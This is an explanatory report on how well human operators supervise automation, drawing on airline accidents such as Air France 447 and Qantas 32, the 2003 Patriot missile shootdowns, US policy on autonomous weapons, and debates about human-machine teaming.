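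About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they don't. With only 16 pilots, this is tentative, and people whose minds wander may be worse at such tasks for other reasons. The study also tested each pilot only once, so the evidence of decline is that all 16 remembered getting considerable training in hand-flying and beacon navigation early in their careers.

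### Recent practice

Larger samples show that hand-flying skills fade as well. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator, with only basic instrument readings. The sample was split evenly between short-haul and long-haul fleets, and between captains and first officers within each. The long-haul pilots, who made only two or three landings a month compared with 16 or 17 for the short-haul pilots, strayed further from the approach path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

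This is consistent with the 747 study, which counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation from the ideal path, which also reflects smaller errors. Pilots can become less precise well before they become unsafe. However, the pilots weren't randomly assigned to fleets, and long-haul crews differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly. Autopilot use also only partly explains their lack of landing practice, because long flights involve fewer landings.

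Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that airline pilots' manual handling in simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) was likewise related to their recent flying experience. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' weaknesses in that study as a degree of rustiness, with few errors that would have mattered in operation. Gillen (2010) reached a harsher conclusion in *Diminishing Skills?*, where 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

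All of these studies measure unaided performance on tasks pilots have already learned, so they provide little evidence about whether a pilot can invent a response to a new situation.

### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 began with a failure much like the one in the simulator. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting speeds. The autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off, and the flight controls dropped into a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling.

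The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew had to recognise that the speed readings were false, then hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until correct readings returned. A procedure for this existed, but neither pilot called for it. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

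The speed readings became valid again within about a minute, so the crew had a second problem to diagnose. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and found the aircraft already falling. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The design of the stall warning made the diagnosis harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data that triggered it, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. It could then start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

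The autopilot detected the disagreement and openly handed control to the crew, so they did not have to catch an error by the autopilot. The takeover failed. The pilot flying handled the aircraft badly at high altitude, neither co-pilot identified the false speeds or the stall, and they did not coordinate their response. Laboratory experiments on people who are out of the loop suggest that such problems are likely, but the participants took over a task they had practised. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude, so they may have lacked the skill from the start instead of losing it to automation. Other crews had experienced blocked probes in cruise and landed safely.

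### Flights that crews saved

On 4 November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart minutes after take-off from Singapore. The fragments damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics, and the cockpit displays filled with alerts. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the alerts and their procedures.

The pilots did not follow all of those procedures. They did not transfer fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. When the landing software could not produce a result, they revised the inputs until it did. The captain also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before committing to an approach. The aircraft stopped with about 150 metres of runway left, and none of the 469 people on board were hurt.

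This crew checked the automation by doubting some of its instructions, and adapted by working out a plan that no single checklist contained. But they had advantages that the Air France crew lacked. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a check flight, the aircraft remained controllable, its speed readings worked, and they had well over an hour to prepare. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) reviewed this flight and four others in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* and concluded that experience helps crews manage malfunctions, while time pressure can hinder them. They call their observations somewhat speculative because they go beyond what the accident reports directly state.

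United Airlines flight 232 shows more extreme improvisation, in a much less automated aircraft. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 failed and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed. The crew, helped by a training pilot who happened to be a passenger, regained limited control by varying the thrust of the remaining two engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City but crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. DC-10 pilots later tried to repeat the landing in a simulator, and investigators concluded that nobody could train crews to do it.

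Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined this flight, Qantas 32 and other accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. They found that crews recognised when a checklist did not fit and worked out solutions by trial and error. They also listed calmness, good communication and a military flying background as helpful. Because they mainly chose flights that crews had rescued, the list can't show how often pilots with the same qualities fail. Accident statistics, in turn, don't show how often crews prevent accidents.

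### Asking pilots to fly by hand more often

More than 60 percent of the accident reports that PARC/CAST reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor. This category includes wrong flap settings and missed taxiways as well as poor flying. Almost every group PARC/CAST interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few had direct evidence, because airlines usually don't collect data on it.

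Earlier in 2013, the FAA had encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in normal flights and in training, citing an increase in manual handling errors. It reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. PARC/CAST went on to recommend that pilots get opportunities to practise and that airlines' automation policies support this. But airlines can't simply leave the autopilot off. PARC/CAST expected future flights to use it more, because new routes through crowded airspace require very precise navigation.

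In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, which audits the FAA, examined the results of the FAA's advice. Gan and Gan report that it found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight, and was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The legal minimums for recent take-offs and landings did not solve either problem, since a pilot can meet them while the autopilot flies nearly everything in between. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had changed how pilots flew, let alone preserved their skill.

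An advisory committee, ACT ARC, followed up with proposals for airlines' policies on managing the flight path in *Recommendation 16-10*, and in 2022 the FAA issued guidance that covers manual flying. Manual flying practice mainly trains pilots to handle the controls. Casner and colleagues also recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis, which can be done on computer-based simulators, and point out that steering by the flight director probably does not maintain instrument-scanning skills.

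### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers and researchers have explored whether more capable cockpits could operate with fewer pilots. In reduced-crew operations, a long-haul flight would carry fewer pilots, and one could fly alone during cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip with help from automation or someone on the ground. Some designers imagine this pilot as a mission manager who sets goals and handles unusual cases. By Bainbridge's reasoning, such a pilot would have little routine work to maintain their skills.

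The second pilot shares the work in an emergency and also checks the first pilot's actions. Sarter and colleagues describe an experiment by Lachter and colleagues (2014) in which two-pilot crews flew abnormal scenarios, either side by side or in separate rooms with a voice link. Performance and workload differed little between the two arrangements, but the separated pilots were less sure who was doing what and which actions the other had completed, because they could not see each other. The similar performance suggests that a remote colleague can share the work, at least when the link holds and the colleague serves only one aircraft. Under some proposals, a ground operator would support several aircraft at once and give one of them full attention only in an emergency.

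In Casner's simulator sessions, the person in the other seat did not point out mistakes, so the sessions roughly show how a pilot performs without an active colleague. On a real flight, a second pilot might have caught some of the missed altitudes and headings. Air France 447 shows that a second pilot, and even a third, may not be enough. It also shows how hard it is for someone returning from rest to understand an emergency already under way. Under the reduced-crew proposal, a resting pilot would have to do the same.

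The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpit designs, they could not sufficiently show that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as flying with two. The unsolved problems included detecting when the lone pilot is incapacitated, managing fatigue and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken, and replacing the cross-checks two pilots make on each other's actions.

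## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air and missile defence system that the US Army has operated since the 1980s. A battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a van from which a small crew runs the engagement. The computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects and, depending on the settings, can fire at it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew, even though people were overseeing the system both times.

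The pilots of Qantas 32 had well over an hour to prepare for their landing, but a Patriot crew may have a minute or less to make its main decision, which is whether to fire.

### An automatic mode built for another war

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. The semi-automatic mode was a small step up from Hawk, an older air defence system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, recalls asking one of the manufacturer's engineers where the rules for automatic firing came from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard.

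The Army briefly deployed Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer did almost everything. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

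Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate Autonomy* points out that a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step, and that a salvo can exceed what people can handle. The Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on it, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

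The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described how poorly this way of operating suited the 2003 war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, a system can be right almost every time and still have mistakes make up a large share of its shots. The two friendly shootdowns in 41,000 sorties amounted to one in 20,500, but they were 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US units. To bring that share down to 1 percent with only nine real missiles to shoot at, Patriot would have had to hit fewer than one friendly flight in 450,000. The designers had a heavy missile attack in mind. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about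 0.2 percent of engagements.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first shootdown, which happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. A Tornado with a crew of two was returning to a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the plane began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery.

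The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They sent a query to the object's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers coded signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. They got no reply and fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

Several earlier failures had deprived the Patriot crew of information that might have saved the Tornado's crew. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications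 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace.

Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence, like Scharre, describes the crew as launching the missile. If Scharre and the Ministry are right, a person in the loop approved the launch and could have refused.

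Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire.

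### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, without injuring anyone.

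The second shootdown came on 2 April:

1. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, possibly because units had set up their radars in a non-standard way.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire.
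3. The batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile was a new type that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. It found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, killing the pilot.

The last step is Hawley's explanation. Scharre considers it possible but reports that Army investigators still did not know why the missile targeted that aircraft.

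Commanders introduced the standby rule to adapt to a failure that their procedures had not prevented. The rule also made a routine order, moving a launcher to ready, the last step before firing when the computer was in automatic mode and already tracking a target. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

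### Brittle crews

To check the computer, the crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt it and something to compare it with, but they had little of either. The computer already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew learned little new when they queried the IFF and got no reply. The operator in the chemical plant, by contrast, could catch a drifting temperature sensor because the pressure gauge worked independently of it.

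The Army had also given crews little reason to doubt the system. Hawley found that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. The prevailing culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown likewise found that training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms.

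After the war Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Lapses in vigilance are a real problem in this job, but they explain little about the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew saw the symbol, queried the IFF and acted in time, so their error is better described as automation bias.

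In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director had to adapt as well as check the system, which meant working out what an ordinary order would do under a safeguard that was about ten days old. The Army's board criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of giving crews practice in using judgement. Crews practised set procedures until they could join the operational rotation, and the Army took success in the drills as evidence that they were ready for combat.

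Hawley observes that drills like these make operators "brittle in the same sense" as the algorithms. A drilled operator handles the cases the trainers specified, much as an algorithm handles the cases its programmers specified. If these cases largely overlap, the operator will tend to fail where the computer fails, and putting a person in the loop adds little protection. The crew may still look competent in every exercise, because the exercises use the cases they trained on.

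Hawley reports no test comparing operators before and after the Army came to rely on automatic mode, so this evidence does not show that the crews' abilities had declined. He reports that after 1991 the Army reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. Many of the operators of 2003 may therefore never have had those abilities, like the recruits Bainbridge described who have never run a plant by hand. How well they could have classified targets without the computer's help is unknown.

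### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley, borrowing a phrase from a book by Donald Norman, places Patriot on the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. The automation is too brittle to run alone, so a person must step in at critical moments. But people are poor at supervising it, for much the same reasons that Bainbridge gave. Automating more of the work does not solve the problem unless the machine becomes reliable enough to run without supervision.

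Organisations usually respond by promising better training. Hawley wants that too, with long hands-on practice on difficult cases, but he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that simulators can prepare people for the extreme situations in which their intervention matters most. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

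If Hawley is right, a rule requiring trained human supervision may not guarantee much. US air and missile defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that resembles the Pentagon's later directive on autonomy in weapons. He has never seen a clear definition of the requirement, and in his experience officials required little more than having somebody at the console. He argues that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

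Hawley's evidence is long experience with one family of weapons, supported by wider research on automation. His 1992 paper gives this evidence some weight, since a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley claims only that researchers can predict what kinds of error will occur, and says they are very weak at predicting when or how often. His doubt about training also concerns where to set the standard. Even without one, the Army could count how many wrong classifications crews catch in exercises to find out whether one training course works better than another.

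Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. In a mass attack, operators who insisted on approving every shot could let missiles through. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when to check it more closely.

### Whether people kept two errors from becoming many

Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, judges the operators more favourably. He accepts that they failed to prevent either shootdown, but argues that they regained control once it was clear that something was wrong, and so prevented "mass fratricide", the destruction of many friendly aircraft. He describes this role as a fail-safe, and separates it from operating the weapon and from making the moral judgement to use it.

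Scharre considers what a Patriot would have done if nobody could watch it or switch it off. The F/A-18 shootdown probably would not have happened again, because its cause was so unusual. The Tornado shootdown had a more ordinary cause, a misclassified aircraft without a working IFF, and could have recurred with enough flights. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Scharre adds that identical software can repeat the same mistake in every battery, whereas people's mistakes vary.

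The record after each shootdown partly supports this. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put launchers on standby. This may have prevented other misclassifications from leading to a launch, though the accounts do not list any such cases, and it did not prevent the second shootdown. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. They did not fire again during the campaign.

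The people who limited the damage were mostly commanders, who changed the rules between engagements. They had days to act and knew that an aircraft was missing, while the operators at the consoles had seconds or minutes and did not know they were wrong. The absence of a third shootdown cannot show that the operators had become better at checking, because they no longer had the authority to fire.

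Withdrawing that authority also left Patriot less able to stop ballistic missiles. Hawley points out that these often arrive before the Air Force can give permission to fire, so in his view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Before the decision, the nine missiles that Patriot needed to stop had caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The fail-safe gave up that defence, which did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more such missiles.

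Scharre's comparison is therefore a good argument for being able to stop a weapon, but a weaker one for having an operator approve each shot. Commanders could also have shut down a battery that fired entirely by itself, as long as they could see what it was doing and still communicate with it.

### How the software reached the crews

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that the Pentagon set Patriot's crews up to fail long before the shootdowns, through the way it bought the system's software. In 1985 Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernise it and followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in order. Soldiers try the system only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Operators must then handle whatever the software cannot, though nobody has checked whether they can.

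In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had lost tracking precision after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

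The weaknesses behind the Tornado shootdown were also known beforehand. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Given these flaws, Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, since they would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer.

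Ding is persuasive about why known faults survived, but he may underrate what better preparation could have done. The British inquiry thought that a short delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed to know only that the batteries were in automatic mode, and could have learned this from a better display or from training. Ding concedes that the false missile track was hard to foresee and better fits a rival theory, that complex systems inevitably produce unexpected interactions.

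He contrasts this with flight-planning software that an Air Force team built with constant feedback from its users. When the software had problems during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This example shows developers and users adapting together, but a Patriot crew facing a wrong classification cannot wait 12 hours.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. The Army moved in that direction, adding another layer of oversight to firing decisions. Trainees now work through incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the computer to confirm or reject its classification. The Army also tried out a new coordination centre in the battalion command post, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement.

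Hawley's team took part in an operational test of the new software and the new centre, and his 2007 report describes the results as discouraging. The unit completed its training events without reaching the intended standard. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Organisers often rewrote the scenarios to suit what the crews could do, which makes a test less informative about how crews would handle unfamiliar situations.

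Hawley also identified a reason why faults in training outlast faults in equipment. The Army's evaluators could require developers to produce a plan for fixing a technical problem. They could also report a weakness in training, but could not require the commands responsible for it to respond.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, in both the system and the training. A year later Hawley gave a less favourable account. He credited the Army with accepting that the computer can be wrong, but reported that:

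- courses were not substantially longer, and most changes were additions to the old curriculum;
- operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient;
- incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script;
- the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

The third point is the most relevant to people's role as a source of adaptability. Crews had rehearsed the failures of 2003 and still had trouble with situations they had not seen before. Hawley gives no numbers, so it is impossible to tell whether these incidents had become rarer.

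Later sources mostly concern equipment and organisation. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) describes the manufacturer's work on a new control display, the first visual redesign in decades. Ding argued in 2024 that the reforms had not changed the Pentagon's basic approach to acquiring such software. According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, the Army plans a common command system for its missile defences, starting with Patriot and the longer-range THAAD, and AI tools are expected to help tell threats apart so that operators can decide faster. A shared command system might have given the battery that shot down the Tornado the wider picture it lacked, but faster decisions would not have helped its crew, who needed a reason to wait.

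## United States policy on human judgment in autonomous weapons

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Department of Defense issued its original directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. The first major update came in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, wrote a commentary on it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described a proposal to write much of it into law.

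### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate levels". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under this wording, a commander who decides where and when to activate an autonomous weapon might be exercising an appropriate level of judgment without ever seeing the individual target.

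Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process when the military need is urgent.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as missiles. These exemptions would probably have covered both of Patriot's modes in 2003, if the directive had existed then. Exempt weapons still have to meet the general rules on design, training and testing. But a weapon can find, identify and rank the targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator makes the final selection, even if the operator doesn't have enough time or information to decide well.

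### Operators, training and tests

The directive's more specific requirements serve the two roles unevenly.

| Requirement | Role it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Displays that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Checking |
| A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get more input from an operator | Adapting, if the operator has to decide how to continue |
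| The armed services certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics | Both |
| The services periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy, including under enemy action | Both |
| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, with analysis of unanticipated behaviour | Neither directly, but good tests leave people with fewer errors and surprises |
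| Monitoring of weapons in service, and software that developers can quickly reprogram | Adapting, by developers and commanders instead of the operator |

The definition of "failure" covers coding errors, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It therefore includes both the errors people are there to catch and the surprises they are there to handle. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

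The directive calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine but sets no equivalent for people, such as the share of false targets an operator must reject. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that its displays and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Nobody has defined that phrase, so it is unclear what would count as passing. The services also certify that operators have had training, which is easier to establish than whether they can do the job. Patriot crews, for example, had passed their drills before the 2003 war. Hawley's uncertainty about what "adequately trained" means applies here too.

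### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

In his 2016 report, Scharre divided the human's part in an attack into three roles. An *essential operator* does something the weapon needs to hit its target. A *moral agent* judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A *fail-safe* can change or stop the attack if the weapon begins to fail, or if circumstances change and the attack is no longer appropriate.

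His example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130 using coordinates from headquarters. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using the picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough for the crew to see what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

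The weapon had not malfunctioned. The officer acted as a check by noticing that the coordinates did not lead to the expected target, then adapted by finding somewhere harmless to send the weapon, which was already in flight. Scharre's fail-safe combines the two roles, although the adaptation is limited. Finding an empty field was a simpler problem than the one the crew of Qantas 32 faced in working out how to land a damaged aircraft. Someone who has only an abort button can respond to a changed situation only by aborting.

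Scharre points out that a person can fill some of these roles without filling all of them. A crew does not need to steer a satellite-guided bomb, but they would still be moral agents and fail-safes if they could see the target area and abort the attack. He expects machines to replace people as essential operators in many circumstances, often with greater accuracy, but thinks the other two roles may be far harder to automate.

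In the church case, though, the officer was an effective fail-safe partly because they were steering the weapon, so they were already watching the picture and had control when the steeple appeared. If designers automate the steering, they have to give the person the picture and control in some other way and keep the person's attention on the target. The laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation suggest that holding that attention may be the hardest part.

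### The C-RAM gun

The counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, or C-RAM, protects American bases by shooting down incoming rounds with a fast-firing gun. Its radars identify and track each round, and its software marks a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. Scharre writes that the system could in theory complete attacks safely and lawfully by itself, but a person must still authorise each one. According to an operator he quotes, the people at the console verify that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way, then press a button, but they do not aim the gun.

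Scharre considers this close to the best arrangement. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than people can, while the operator can react to something unforeseen. He judges the danger of an automated system by its *damage potential*, which depends on how harmful a wrong action is and how long the system can continue before someone corrects it. Suppose a gun can attack a new target every five seconds, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to realise it is attacking the wrong targets. If the supervisor is on the loop, the gun could make about six mistaken attacks. If the gun needs approval for each attack, an operator who examines every target could prevent all six, but one who presses the button out of habit will approve them all.

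Scharre was aware of this problem and warned that unwarranted trust, like that of the Patriot crews, would leave a human in the loop "in name only". He called for training that requires operators to use their judgment. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) suspect that automation bias may already have left C-RAM's operators in the loop in name only.

Neither Scharre nor Sparrow and Henschke report how many wrong targets C-RAM operators have rejected or approved, or whether those numbers changed with experience, so it is unknown whether operators' ability to check targets has declined. Operators who have never aimed the gun have no aiming skill to lose. The Army could measure how well operators check targets by adding false ones to exercises and counting how many they reject. The Tornado shootdown suggests that the Army should also ask whether operators have any information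 that does not come from the radars the system uses.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had that kind of independent knowledge. On 26 September 1983 an automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Scharre uses the case to show the value of human judgment, though he acknowledges that nobody knows what Soviet commanders would have done with a report of an attack. A C-RAM operator has much less time than Petrov had, and may have little to compare the radar picture with.

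### The argument from chess

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that machines are fast and precise but brittle, while people can handle ambiguity and change. He concluded that the two work best together, an arrangement he calls *centaur warfighting*.

Scharre's main evidence was chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and a year later he founded a form of the game in which people play with the help of chess programs, or engines. The engine finds mistakes and opportunities that the person missed, while the person manages the strategy, directs the engine to the most promising lines and decides what to do when engines recommend different moves. Scharre wrote that these teams, called centaurs, played better than people or engines alone.

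Fast games are an exception, according to a footnote in the 2016 report. When a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing to the engine and may make its play worse. Scharre expected the same to become true of slower games as engines improved, until people added nothing however much time they had. He compared the fast games to mass rocket and missile attacks, which can overwhelm human operators.

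The footnote considerably weakens his main argument. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute, so by the chess analogy they might have added nothing. If the limit keeps moving, an arrangement that works well today may stop working when the machine improves, even if the person is as skilled as before.

Scharre's source for the footnote was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. The post's title suggested that a turning point in human-computer chess might be near. Engines have become much stronger since then. A person with an engine still easily beats a person without one, but it is doubtful whether people still add anything to the best engines, even in slow games. Scharre gave no results from matches between human-machine teams and engines playing alone. His statement that such teams are the world's best chess players is therefore poor evidence about chess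 in 2026.

Chess may also be the wrong comparison. Its rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and every legal move is one the programmers specified. People oversee weapons partly to handle surprises that have no equivalent in chess, such as a church where a radar should be. Even if chess engines need no human help, autonomous weapons might. But the same objection applies to the early success of centaurs, teams of a person and a chess engine, which cannot show that people and weapons work well together.

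Scharre wrote in 2015 that the limits he described in machines would remain "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those methods have since advanced greatly. Finding out how brittle a particular weapon still is, and whether its operators make up for that, requires testing them together in conditions for which neither was prepared.

### Machines that direct people

Sparrow and Henschke think that machines will often be in charge of these teams. As an alternative to the centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body, they propose the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI has progressed faster than robotics, so software can already identify and rank targets, while robots still struggle with mud, snow, cluttered buildings and loading weapons. It may therefore be easier to replace the person who makes the decisions than the person who does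 the physical work.

Their best-known civilian example is Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices tell workers what to collect and where to find it. The software assigns goods to whatever locations will save time, not to fixed places, so the workers could not find them without it. Workers can still see a blocked aisle or a broken package, but they have little basis for questioning the software's plan.

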